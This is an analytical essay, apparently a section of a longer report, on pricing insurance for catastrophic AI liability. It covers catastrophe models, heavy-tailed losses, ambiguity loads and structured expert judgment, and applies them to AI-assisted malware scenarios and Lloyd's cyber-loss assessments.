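For example, one storm in the simulation might bring winds of 120 miles an hour to a wooden house worth $300,000. If such houses lose 20% of their value at that speed, the damage is $60,000, and with a $5,000 retention the insurer pays $55,000. The model adds up the payments across all houses and storms, then divides the total by the number of simulated years to get the pure premium for the whole portfolio. The insurer can also see how much it would lose in the worst year out of 100, which it could not learn from ten years of claims.

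Insurers were slow to accept this method. In the early 1990s they estimated catastrophe losses from the premiums they collected and didn't track how much property they insured in each place, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Reinsurers usually had figures for whole states. "If you got county level data that would be crazy granular back then," an Aon broker recalled in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). Coastal property had become far more valuable, but no major hurricane had struck a densely populated area for decades. Hurricane Hugo cost insurers only $4 billion in 1989, and many in the industry thought a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion, according to Insurance & Technology.

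Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in August 1992. Within hours AIR, a modelling firm founded by Karen Clark, estimated insured losses at up to $13 billion. Clients' reactions to the faxed estimate ranged from "skepticism to outrage", a vice president of the firm told Business Insurance (2012). Insured losses eventually reached $15.5 billion. Eleven insurers became insolvent, leaving nearly 25,000 claims worth a total of $500 million unpaid, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). AIR had offered its hurricane model for five years by then and had about 30 clients, Clark recalls in Johnson (2017), *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*. After Andrew, reinsurers and then primary insurers widely adopted catastrophe models.

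Much of this story comes from people who sold the models, but the final bill supports their account. AIR made its estimate after the storm had come ashore, when it already knew the track and the wind speeds. The estimate's success therefore tested the exposure and vulnerability steps of the method, but gave no evidence of how often such storms happen. For that, modellers had long weather records. Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, argued that the damage should have surprised nobody and that Andrew was far from the worst storm insurers should expect.

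### The same steps for an AI scenario

In a hypothetical scenario, a criminal group uses a frontier developer's model to write malicious code that spreads through a popular accounting program. Thousands of companies have to stop work, and they sue the developer for failing to block the request. The developer has the policy described above, which pays up to $300 million above a $100 million retention.

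*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is the closest thing to a catastrophe model for a risk with no paid claims. The paper applies its method to cyber attacks that use AI. It divides each scenario into how often someone starts it, the probability that the whole sequence of events follows, and the harm that results. One reason it gives for using numbers is that people can check them. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly harm doesn't change, somebody will notice, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong.

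An insurer needs one more step for the developer than for a house, which is to estimate whether the developer would owe damages.

| Step | Input for the AI scenario | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Attempts per year, and the chance that one succeeds with the model's help | Partly: records of past attacks and tests of models, but no measured success rate |
| Exposure | Companies that use the accounting program, and what a day's shutdown costs each | Partly: cyber insurers have data on their own customers |
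| Vulnerability | Days of lost work and the cost of restoring data | Partly: claims from earlier attacks |
| Liability | Chance that courts hold the developer responsible, and for how much | No |
| Financial terms | Retention and limit | Yes |

Past cyberattacks give only a rough guide to cost. WannaCry and NotPetya were both self-spreading malware from 2017, but Trout puts the insured losses at $60 million for WannaCry and $3 billion for NotPetya, fifty times as much. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, is suitably cautious with loss records from other fields. It uses cyber claims to help identify the components of a loss and reports on software failures to help list what can go wrong, but it uses neither to estimate how often AI agents will cause losses.

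In a different scenario, the AI model itself fails. To measure its exposure, an insurer would then need to know which model each customer uses, and insurers rarely do. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. A reinsurer can infer from that share that a failure could be widespread, but an insurer can't use it to identify which of its own policies would suffer losses.

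Invented numbers show what the missing inputs do to the price of the accounting scenario. Suppose criminals make 40 attempts a year and one in 2,000 succeeds, so that the attack happens with a frequency of 0.02 a year. It infects 20,000 companies at an average cost of $250,000, for a total of $5 billion. The insurer puts the chance that courts make the developer pay at least $400 million at 20%, and ignores smaller awards. The pure premium is

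0.02 × 0.2 × $300 million = $1.2 million.

The number of attempts, their success rate and the chance of liability are all guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the pure premium could be anywhere from about $44,000 to $32 million. The errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower, but it is still too wide for an insurer to compete on price with any confidence. The estimated harm of $5 billion matters much less, because the insurer would pay no more than $300 million even if the harm were $50 billion.

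### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

The scenario also covers only one route to a loss. A complete model would add up every route, but modellers can include only the routes that someone has written down. A hurricane modeller can be fairly sure that the next storm will resemble the simulated ones. Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI analysts lack this assurance, and sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. An insurer that relies on past losses prices only the first group and in effect charges nothing for the other two.

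Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team regularly write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to curb both alarm and complacency, because an implausible disaster is harder to believe once someone has to spell out each step. That seems right for individual scenarios, but nobody can tell when the list is complete, and the total expected loss rises with each scenario added.

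The COVID-19 pandemic illustrates how much it matters to have a peril on the list. According to Trout's review of how insurers price catastrophes, life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses, partly because courts rejected exclusions the insurers had relied on. Trout concludes that insurers price a recognised but uncertain risk quite well and fail badly when they haven't considered the risk at all. However, life insurers could calibrate their models to records of earlier epidemics, and putting an AI scenario on the list doesn't supply comparable records.

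### Heavy tails

An insurer that correctly estimates how often losses happen must still estimate how large they will be. Catastrophic losses often have a heavy tail, which means extreme losses are rare but much more likely than they would be under a bell curve.

Take an AI accident that costs at least $100 million and $200 million on average. If the losses above $100 million follow a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is ($100 million / x)^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. An average of $200 million corresponds to α = 2, and one accident in 400 then costs more than $2 billion. The simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' formula uses an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. With the same average of $200 million, it would put only one accident in 22,000 above $2 billion. (They mention that far more complicated versions are possible.)

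The shape of the tail has little effect on the price of a low layer, but it can be the main factor in the price of a high one. The table shows the expected payment per accident.

| Layer | α = 2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $200 million | $50 million | $69 million |
| $1 billion to $2 billion | $5 million | $69 million |
| $10 billion to $20 billion | $0.5 million | $69 million |

The insurer would need many accidents to tell whether α is 1 or 2. Of 20 accidents that cost at least $100 million, it should expect five to exceed $200 million if α is 2, and ten if α is 1. If α is 1, the average loss is infinite, so no premium would be high enough for unlimited cover, but a limit on the payout makes the insurer's expected payment finite.

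Trout, Koyejo and colleagues see signs that the tail of AI losses is getting heavier, since the worst known incidents have progressed from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. This evidence is suggestive at best, because far more people use AI now, and the largest of a million losses will usually exceed the largest of a thousand even if the distribution hasn't changed.

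A policy with a small chance of a large payout also ties up capital. Suppose the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a full loss on the developer's $300 million policy, which gives a pure premium of $3 million. If it has to hold an extra $200 million in case the loss happens, and its investors want a 10% return for putting that money at risk, the capital charge is $20 million, nearly seven times the pure premium.

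*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates a market for AI insurance, includes loads of this kind. It calculates the premium from expected loss, a stress load and expenses, then raises it with several multipliers, including 2.56 for extreme losses and 2.95 for general pricing. These values are settings in the simulation, and no insurer has had to sell a policy at the resulting price.

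### What insurers charge for ambiguity

There is better evidence on how insurers respond when they doubt their own estimates. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys of underwriters, actuaries and reinsurers. The underwriters' survey went to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies, and 43 returned a total of 171 questionnaires. One scenario concerned an underground storage tank that might leak toxic chemicals. The best estimates were a 1% chance that it would leak and a $1 million loss if it did, so the expected loss was $10,000.

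Each underwriter priced four versions of the risk. Either all experts agreed on the probability or they disagreed widely, and the loss was either exactly $1 million or anywhere from zero to $2 million. The best estimates were the same in all four versions. Kunreuther and colleagues asked only for pure premiums, which exclude expenses and profit.

| Probability | Size of loss | Average response, as a premium | Multiple of expected loss |
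|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | Known | $17,500 | 1.75 |
| Experts agree | Uncertain | $24,400 | 2.44 |
| Experts disagree | Known | $27,000 | 2.70 |
| Experts disagree | Uncertain | $32,300 | 3.23 |

Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. The underwriters charged more than the expected loss even when they knew both the probability and the loss. Kunreuther and colleagues think this may reflect the other risks already in the underwriters' portfolios. Uncertainty about both the probability and the loss raised the price by another 85%.

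Ambiguity about the probability of a loss raised prices much more when many policies could have claims at once. The actuaries' survey drew 463 valid responses, though only 14 to 22 people priced each version of the scenario. They priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair, so the expected cost was $1 per computer. If the failures were independent, the median price was about $1.05 with a known probability and $2 with an ambiguous one. If either all the computers or none would fail, the median rose from about $1.22 with a known probability to $11.11 with an ambiguous one, which would be the expected cost if the chance of failure were about 11%. A fault in a widely used AI model would also have an ambiguous probability and could cause many claims at once.

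The reinsurers' survey is weaker, because only 123 of 1,390 questionnaires came back with valid answers. For an unnamed peril with a known probability and loss, the reinsurers charged slightly less than the expected loss, so they don't seem to overprice everything. Interviews suggested that they would probably sell cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but tended to refuse at any price if they suspected "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". A developer could be charged more because experts disagree about catastrophic AI, or refused cover because it knows more about its own models than a reinsurer does.

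These answers are more than thirty years old, and the people who gave them had no money at stake. They also concern a best estimate of 1%, while experts on AI may not agree on a best estimate. The multiples are therefore better evidence that insurers charge for ambiguity than of how much they would charge a frontier developer.

Insurers can have good reason to charge for uncertainty. Suppose ten insurers estimate the same risk and the one with the lowest price wins the business. The winner will often be the insurer that underestimated the risk most, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that insurers charge for uncertainty to protect themselves from the winner's curse. *Ambiguity and insurance* derives a similar charge by modelling an insurer that maximises profit while keeping its chance of ruin low across a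 range of estimates. Under general conditions, a more ambiguous portfolio requires at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one, and any extra capital has to be paid for, which can raise the premium.

Insurers can also charge for the same uncertainty more than once. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an actuary may raise the estimate before passing it to an underwriter, who raises it again without knowing about the first increase. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 50%, the price is almost 3.4 times the original estimate. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries disclose their adjustments, which takes little effort and would make it easier to see how much of an AI premium reflects expected loss.

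### Working backwards from a quoted rate

An observer who knows insurers' loads can work backward from their premiums to the loss they expect. Trout reports, from conversations with insurers, that a few might offer frontier developers up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover if the law required developers to buy it. The premium would be about 6 to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber policies and 0.3 to 3% for technology companies' typical errors and omissions (E&O) policies. Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer limits much above $500 million.

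At 8%, a $300 million policy costs $24 million a year. Insurers typically aim for a loss ratio of 40 to 60%, meaning that they expect to pay out that share of their premiums in claims. At 50%, the insurer expects to pay $12 million a year. If every loss exhausts the limit, that implies a 4% chance of a loss each year, or one every 25 years. Put briefly,

implied yearly probability = rate on line × loss ratio.

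| Rate on line | Loss ratio 40% | Loss ratio 50% | Loss ratio 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 8% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

The price that implies a 4% yearly chance of a full-limit loss is also consistent with an 8% yearly chance of a $150 million loss, since smaller losses would have to be more frequent to cost the same. If the policy covered ordinary claims too, a loss of that size might come from a lawsuit that involved no catastrophe. The 4% therefore shouldn't be read as insurers' forecast of an AI catastrophe.

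More importantly, the 50% loss ratio comes from ordinary insurance, and the insurer may add much more for ambiguity. If it inflated its estimate as much as the underwriters did for the leaking tank, its real estimate would be about 1.2% a year. If it inflated it as much as the actuaries did for the computers that all fail together, the figure would be below 0.4%. The same $24 million premium could therefore reflect estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of ten. Five years without an event can't settle which estimate is right, because the chance of that is 82% at a yearly risk of 4% and 98% at 0.4%.

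Trout describes a precedent for this kind of inference. In 1981, researchers calculated that the premiums charged by American nuclear insurers implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while the leading government-commissioned study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Raising a premium to cover uncertainty also raises the implied accident frequency, so caution may partly explain why the insurers' figure was closer. They had also sold policies at these premiums and would have lost money if they had charged too little.

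The 6 to 10% range has no such backing. It comes from what some insurers told a researcher at an AI insurer about policies they had not sold. If they took the price of a difficult technology policy and added a margin, working backwards recovers only that margin. The price of a signed policy would be better evidence, and so would the return investors demand on a bond that loses its value in an AI disaster, although both would still include a charge for ambiguity.

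## Can structured expert judgment replace claims data?

An insurer without claims data has to set prices mostly from experts' estimates. Structured expert judgment is a formal procedure for eliciting, testing and combining experts' probability estimates. Analysts have used it for reactor safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, where records are too short or sparse to settle the question. The version with the most supporting evidence is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s to test experts before relying on their answers.

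### How Cooke's classical model works

Suppose an insurer wants to know how many days companies would be out of action after an attack with AI-written malware. An analyst using the classical model would take these steps:

1. Each expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 2, 6 and 20 days sees a 5% chance of a shutdown shorter than 2 days, an even chance of one shorter than 6, and a 5% chance of one longer than 20.
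2. The experts answer seed questions in the same form. These concern quantities in their field that the analyst knows, or will soon find out, and the experts don't. One might ask how long a particular group of hospitals took to recover from a past attack.
3. The analyst compares the answers with the truth and gives each expert a calibration score. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the expert's lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above the highest.
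4. Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions.
6. The weighted average of the experts' probability distributions becomes the panel's answer.

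Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula for calibration. With N seed questions, let s_k be the share of true values that fell in interval k and p_k the share that should have. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k).

The calibration score is the probability of a T at least this large if the expert's quantiles are right. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows two invented experts who each answer ten seed questions.

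| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to median | Median to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The overconfident expert claimed to be 90% sure of every range but missed on six questions out of ten. Even if those ranges were narrow enough to earn twice the information score, the expert's weight would be only about 0.5%.

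### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, relies on experts exchanging their reasons. Experts first make their estimates independently and explain them in writing. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over further rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of prominent experts on the others. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour.

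IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how likely the true value is to lie between the lowest and highest. The experts discuss their answers to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, then estimate again. They don't have to agree, because the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts IDEA to reduce overconfidence.

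An organiser can run Delphi or IDEA without testing how well the experts estimate. Delphi panels may also converge on a wrong number. An organiser can combine discussion with seed questions, but that takes more of the experts' time.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Most experts fail Cooke's test of statistical accuracy. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviews 49 studies carried out since 2006, on subjects from sea level to terrorism. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed at the usual 5% level. An insurer that hired one of them at random would therefore have had about a one in four chance of getting a statistically accurate adviser, although most panels contained at least one.

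The differences between experts don't seem to be due to luck. For each of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the panel's members a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if all the experts were equally good.

Knowing that some experts are better is useful only if their scores on some questions predict their performance on others. Researchers usually can't check the answers to the questions that matter, so they test this by splitting the seed questions, whose answers they know. With ten seeds, they set the experts' weights using eight, test the panel's combined judgment on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible splits. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that weighting experts by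 performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which covered more studies, found the same in 42 of 49.

Performance weights outperformed equal weights because they produced narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the test questions was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. That trade-off is questionable for a catastrophe insurer, which may lose a customer if its range is too wide but could have to pay the full policy limit if its range is too narrow.

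Cooke is also testing his own method with his own measure of success. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early comparisons scored the methods with the classical model's own formula, on the same seed questions that had set the experts' weights. Using some questions to set the weights and the rest to test them fixes the reuse of questions, but the comparison still relies on the classical model's formula.

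A simpler measure is the distance between the panel's central estimate and the true value. In the 2020 paper, averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as combining their full distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining them with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for full distributions, and performance weighting reduced the error by only about another 12%. An insurer without good seed questions can still get much of the benefit by asking every expert for a range.

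### How the combining rule changes the price

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%. An insurer is considering a policy with a $1 billion limit, which any such catastrophe would exhaust. The pure premium is $1 million if the first expert is right and $50 million if the second is. The insurer has to combine the two estimates, and common rules for doing so give very different prices.

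| Rule | Combined probability | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.55% | $25.5 million |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.71% | $7.1 million |
| Weighted arithmetic mean, 90% on the lower estimate | 0.59% | $5.9 million |
| Weighted arithmetic mean, 90% on the higher estimate | 4.51% | $45.1 million |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one expert is right and the insurer has no idea which. The insurer should then expect to pay half of $1 million plus half of $50 million in claims each year, or $25.5 million. If it charged $7.1 million, it would expect to lose $18.4 million a year.

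The geometric mean makes sense if the experts are all making the same rough measurement, with errors that multiply or divide the true figure. It also limits the influence of one extreme answer. If nine experts said 0.1% and a tenth said 5%, the arithmetic mean would be 0.59%, and the tenth expert's estimate would account for 85% of the price. The geometric mean would be 0.15%. But the tenth expert may be the only one to have noticed a real danger, and an insurer selling catastrophe cover shouldn't discount that estimate without checking it. The arithmetic mean is the safer default for setting a premium, provided the insurer finds out why the highest estimate is so high.

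Cooke's model uses a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' whole distributions. A common shortcut is to average their quantiles instead, which can give absurd results. If one expert's 90% range for the length of a shutdown is 0 to 1 day and another's is 10 to 11 days, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6 days, which both experts consider very unlikely. In a real case from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were quite close to 200.

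### What AI panels have estimated so far

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for measuring AI risk, has tried to turn benchmark scores into probabilities. In its pilot (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*), experts considered a criminal group that had already got into a large company's systems and now needed working malware. The experts started from a 25% chance that the group would succeed without AI. The organisers showed them five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and 5.5 hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve.

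The organisers invited 20 experts, and seven completed the two-hour workshop, working in two separate groups. The organisers excluded two experts for misreading the question. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The table shows the five estimates published for the fourth puzzle.

| Group | First estimate | After discussion |
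|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% |
| A | 40% | 55% |
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 35% | 33% |
| B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought that such a capable model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about the messier work of building real malware. A premium is proportional to this probability, so group A's price would be about three quarters higher than group B's. Five people are too few to support either price, but the pilot identified the question an insurer would need to answer, which is whether a model that solves such puzzles would also help criminals build real malware.

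SaferAI's next, more ambitious study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage by states. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized companies, which alone could require 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the team prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

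Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these quantities, the human panel's estimate of how much AI raises the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The human experts also made some odd mistakes. One apparently ignored the starting value and gave a figure a third as large, although the question was how much AI would add. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and insurers should follow that advice.

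*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe from a much larger panel. The researchers ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts in late 2025, with funding from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, with catastrophe defined as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to institutions on a civilisational scale. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

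A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, so the pure premium on a $1 billion limit would be $47 million if every such catastrophe exhausted the policy. Charging on that basis would be a mistake, because the definition of catastrophe includes harm to democracy and other losses that no liability policy would pay for, and a court might not hold any developer responsible for the rest. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. An insurer would have to ask experts how likely a payment is under a particular policy.

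### Experts have underestimated AI progress

These panels' estimates can't be checked against a catastrophe because none has occurred, but forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked against results. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress was much faster than they expected. They underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it by more than the forecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

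These errors all run in the same direction, and performance weights can't correct that. Colson and Cooke warn that the word "calibration" misleads engineers, who take it to mean adjusting each expert's answers as they would adjust a faulty instrument. The classical model only weights the experts and leaves their answers unchanged. If every expert on the panel guesses too low, the least mistaken gets the most weight and the combined answer is still too low.

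Experts who underestimate AI capabilities don't necessarily underestimate losses. A more capable model can help defenders as well as attackers, and an insurer pays only if somebody misuses the model or loses control of it. The experts' forecasting record is a better reason to distrust narrow ranges than to multiply every estimate by a fixed amount.

### Seed questions that don't resemble a catastrophe

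An insurer could write good seed questions about ransomware payments, recovery times or software faults, but none of these would resemble a catastrophe. Scoring experts on some seed questions and checking those scores against the rest shows that skill carries over from one answerable question to another. This is weaker evidence that it carries over to events nobody has seen.

The test also provides very little evidence of how well experts judge extremes. Suppose an expert estimates the loss that should be exceeded only once in 200 years. If the expert is right about such levels, ten seed questions have about a 5% chance of producing a value that extreme. Getting no surprises in ten questions therefore doesn't show that the expert can judge the tail, where catastrophe cover pays out.

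A well-calibrated expert can also fail the test when the seed questions are related. If all ten asked about year-end benchmark scores, one unexpectedly good year for AI would make all ten scores higher than the experts predicted, and a well-calibrated expert could fail because of that single surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, on political violence, conflict and oil markets, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions were only as informative as 11 to 13 independent ones.

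The best approach is to ask experts about each step of a catastrophe model rather than about the catastrophe as a whole. The insurer can then test their judgment on steps that have historical data, such as recovery times. Other steps, such as the developer's liability, remain untested, but the insurer knows which ones they are.

### Shared sources, shared interests

Experts on AI risk read the same papers and often know one another, so their errors can be correlated, and the first section's formula for correlated policies applies to them as well. Averaging nine independent estimates cuts the error to a third of one expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to about three quarters, a smaller reduction than two independent experts would achieve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a newer source of correlation, in which many forecasters may privately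 consult the same AI model.

Many of the experts also have something to gain. Insurers and their advisers can profit from alarm about AI, and developers' staff benefit if cover is cheap. The same people appear repeatedly. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, and Malcolm Murray, who led both SaferAI studies, both co-authored the 272-expert Delphi with many others. Anonymity reduces the pressure on individuals but prevents an insurer from checking whether experts with a commercial interest gave different numbers. Seed questions help a little because experts can't tell which wrong answer would be profitable, but they could still answer those questions honestly and then exaggerate the catastrophic risk.

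Using simulated experts also creates a conflict of interest. An insurer that used a panel run on Claude to price Anthropic's liability would be relying on Anthropic's own product. The simulated panel's lower figures in the SaferAI study aren't evidence of favouritism, but an insurer would be wise to repeat the exercise with models from other companies.

### Estimates that age with each model

By the end of a Delphi study, AI agents may be able to complete tasks nearly twice as long as they could at the start. Experts' views can also change a lot between surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast for when AI could do every task as well as people was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

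SaferAI uses benchmarks partly to address this problem. Experts estimate the risk at several levels of ability, and when a new model reaches the next level, the insurer switches to the estimate for that level without reconvening the panel. The method works until models pass the hardest task in the benchmark. Models got closer to that point in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, solved more than half.

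Lorenz and Fritz propose a faster method, a Delphi in which AI models play all the experts and the facilitator. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.) They tested it by hiding one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Estimates from the two strongest models tested correlated closely with the true scores, at 0.91 to 0.98. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the situation an insurer faces each time a developer releases a stronger model.

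### What an insurer can do with a range

An insurer can decide whether to sell a policy without believing any single estimate. Suppose a developer offers $30 million for the $1 billion limit, and the insurer needs $10 million of that for expenses and capital. The remaining $20 million covers a yearly probability of a full payout of up to 2%. The insurer can ask its experts whether the probability is above or below 2%, which may be easier to answer than what the probability is. If one expert says 0.1% and the other says 5%, they disagree about whether the premium is high enough.

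The insurer could then raise the premium to $60 million, which would cover its costs even if the higher estimate is right. If the developer won't pay that much, the insurer could offer a limit of $100 million, on which the expected loss is at most $5 million a year at any probability in the range. It would still need enough capital to pay the full $100 million if the catastrophe happened. If the developer rejects the lower limit as well, the insurer can refuse coverage, and it will have a record of which disagreement prevented the sale.

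Those records are useful only if they include the experts' reasons. When Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panel disagreed with the human one about ransomware, they read the explanations and traced the gap to an ambiguous question. After they reworded it, the estimates were consistent. An insurer that keeps only the final probability can't make that kind of correction or tell whether the expert already raised the figure to account for ambiguity.

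The recorded disagreement over SaferAI's malware scenario is about whether a model's ability to solve puzzles makes criminals better at building malware. The insurer, or a developer that wants cover, could pay for an experiment in which some people attempt a realistic task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The result could show which group of experts was closer on that step and so narrow the range the insurer has to price, though it wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

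## What do Lloyd's and reinsurer scenarios say about AI losses?

An insurer can work out what it would owe after a catastrophe by assuming that the event has happened, without deciding how likely it is. Insurers call this a deterministic scenario because they fix the event in advance.

### From an event to a loss

An insurer can estimate what it would pay if a popular payroll program stopped working for the last three days of March. It looks up which customers use the program, estimates what the outage would cost each of them, and applies the retention and limit in each policy. If 400 customers use the program and the insurer would pay each of them $250,000 on average, the scenario loss is $100 million. The US government's exercise about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta uses the same method.

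If the insurer could survive a loss of $60 million but not $100 million, it can lower its limits until the average payment is $150,000, cover fewer companies that use the program, or buy reinsurance for the other $40 million. The insurer may also discover, before any failure, that it doesn't know which customers use the program.

The insurer can't set a premium from the scenario alone, because the premium also depends on how often the loss is expected to happen. A $100 million loss that happens once in 20 years costs $5 million a year on average, while the same loss once in 500 years costs $200,000 a year. Insurers express this frequency as a return period. If a $100 million loss has a return period of 200 years, the insurer has a 0.5% chance each year of losing at least that much. That chance covers every event that could cost $100 million or more, so the insurer needs a full catastrophe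 model to calculate it.

### Lloyd's on generative AI and cyber attacks

In 2015 Lloyd's of London and Cambridge University's Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario about a cyber attack on the American power grid. Lloyd's report on AI, *Generative AI* (2024), was less specific. It graded four drivers of cyber losses by how strong the evidence was that AI would change them and how much AI could change them.

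| Driver of cyber losses | What AI could change | Evidence | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Searching code for flaws becomes far cheaper | High | Very high |
| Planning attacks | Software picks targets and writes convincing messages to them | High | High |
| Criminals' risk and reward | Attackers become harder to identify | Low | Low to medium |
| Single points of failure | Many companies depend on a few AI providers | Low or medium | Medium to high, or very high |

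The last row has two sets of grades because Lloyd's used lower ones in its summary table and higher ones in its detailed discussion. The grades differ on the driver that matters most for accumulation, so an insurer shouldn't treat them as very precise.

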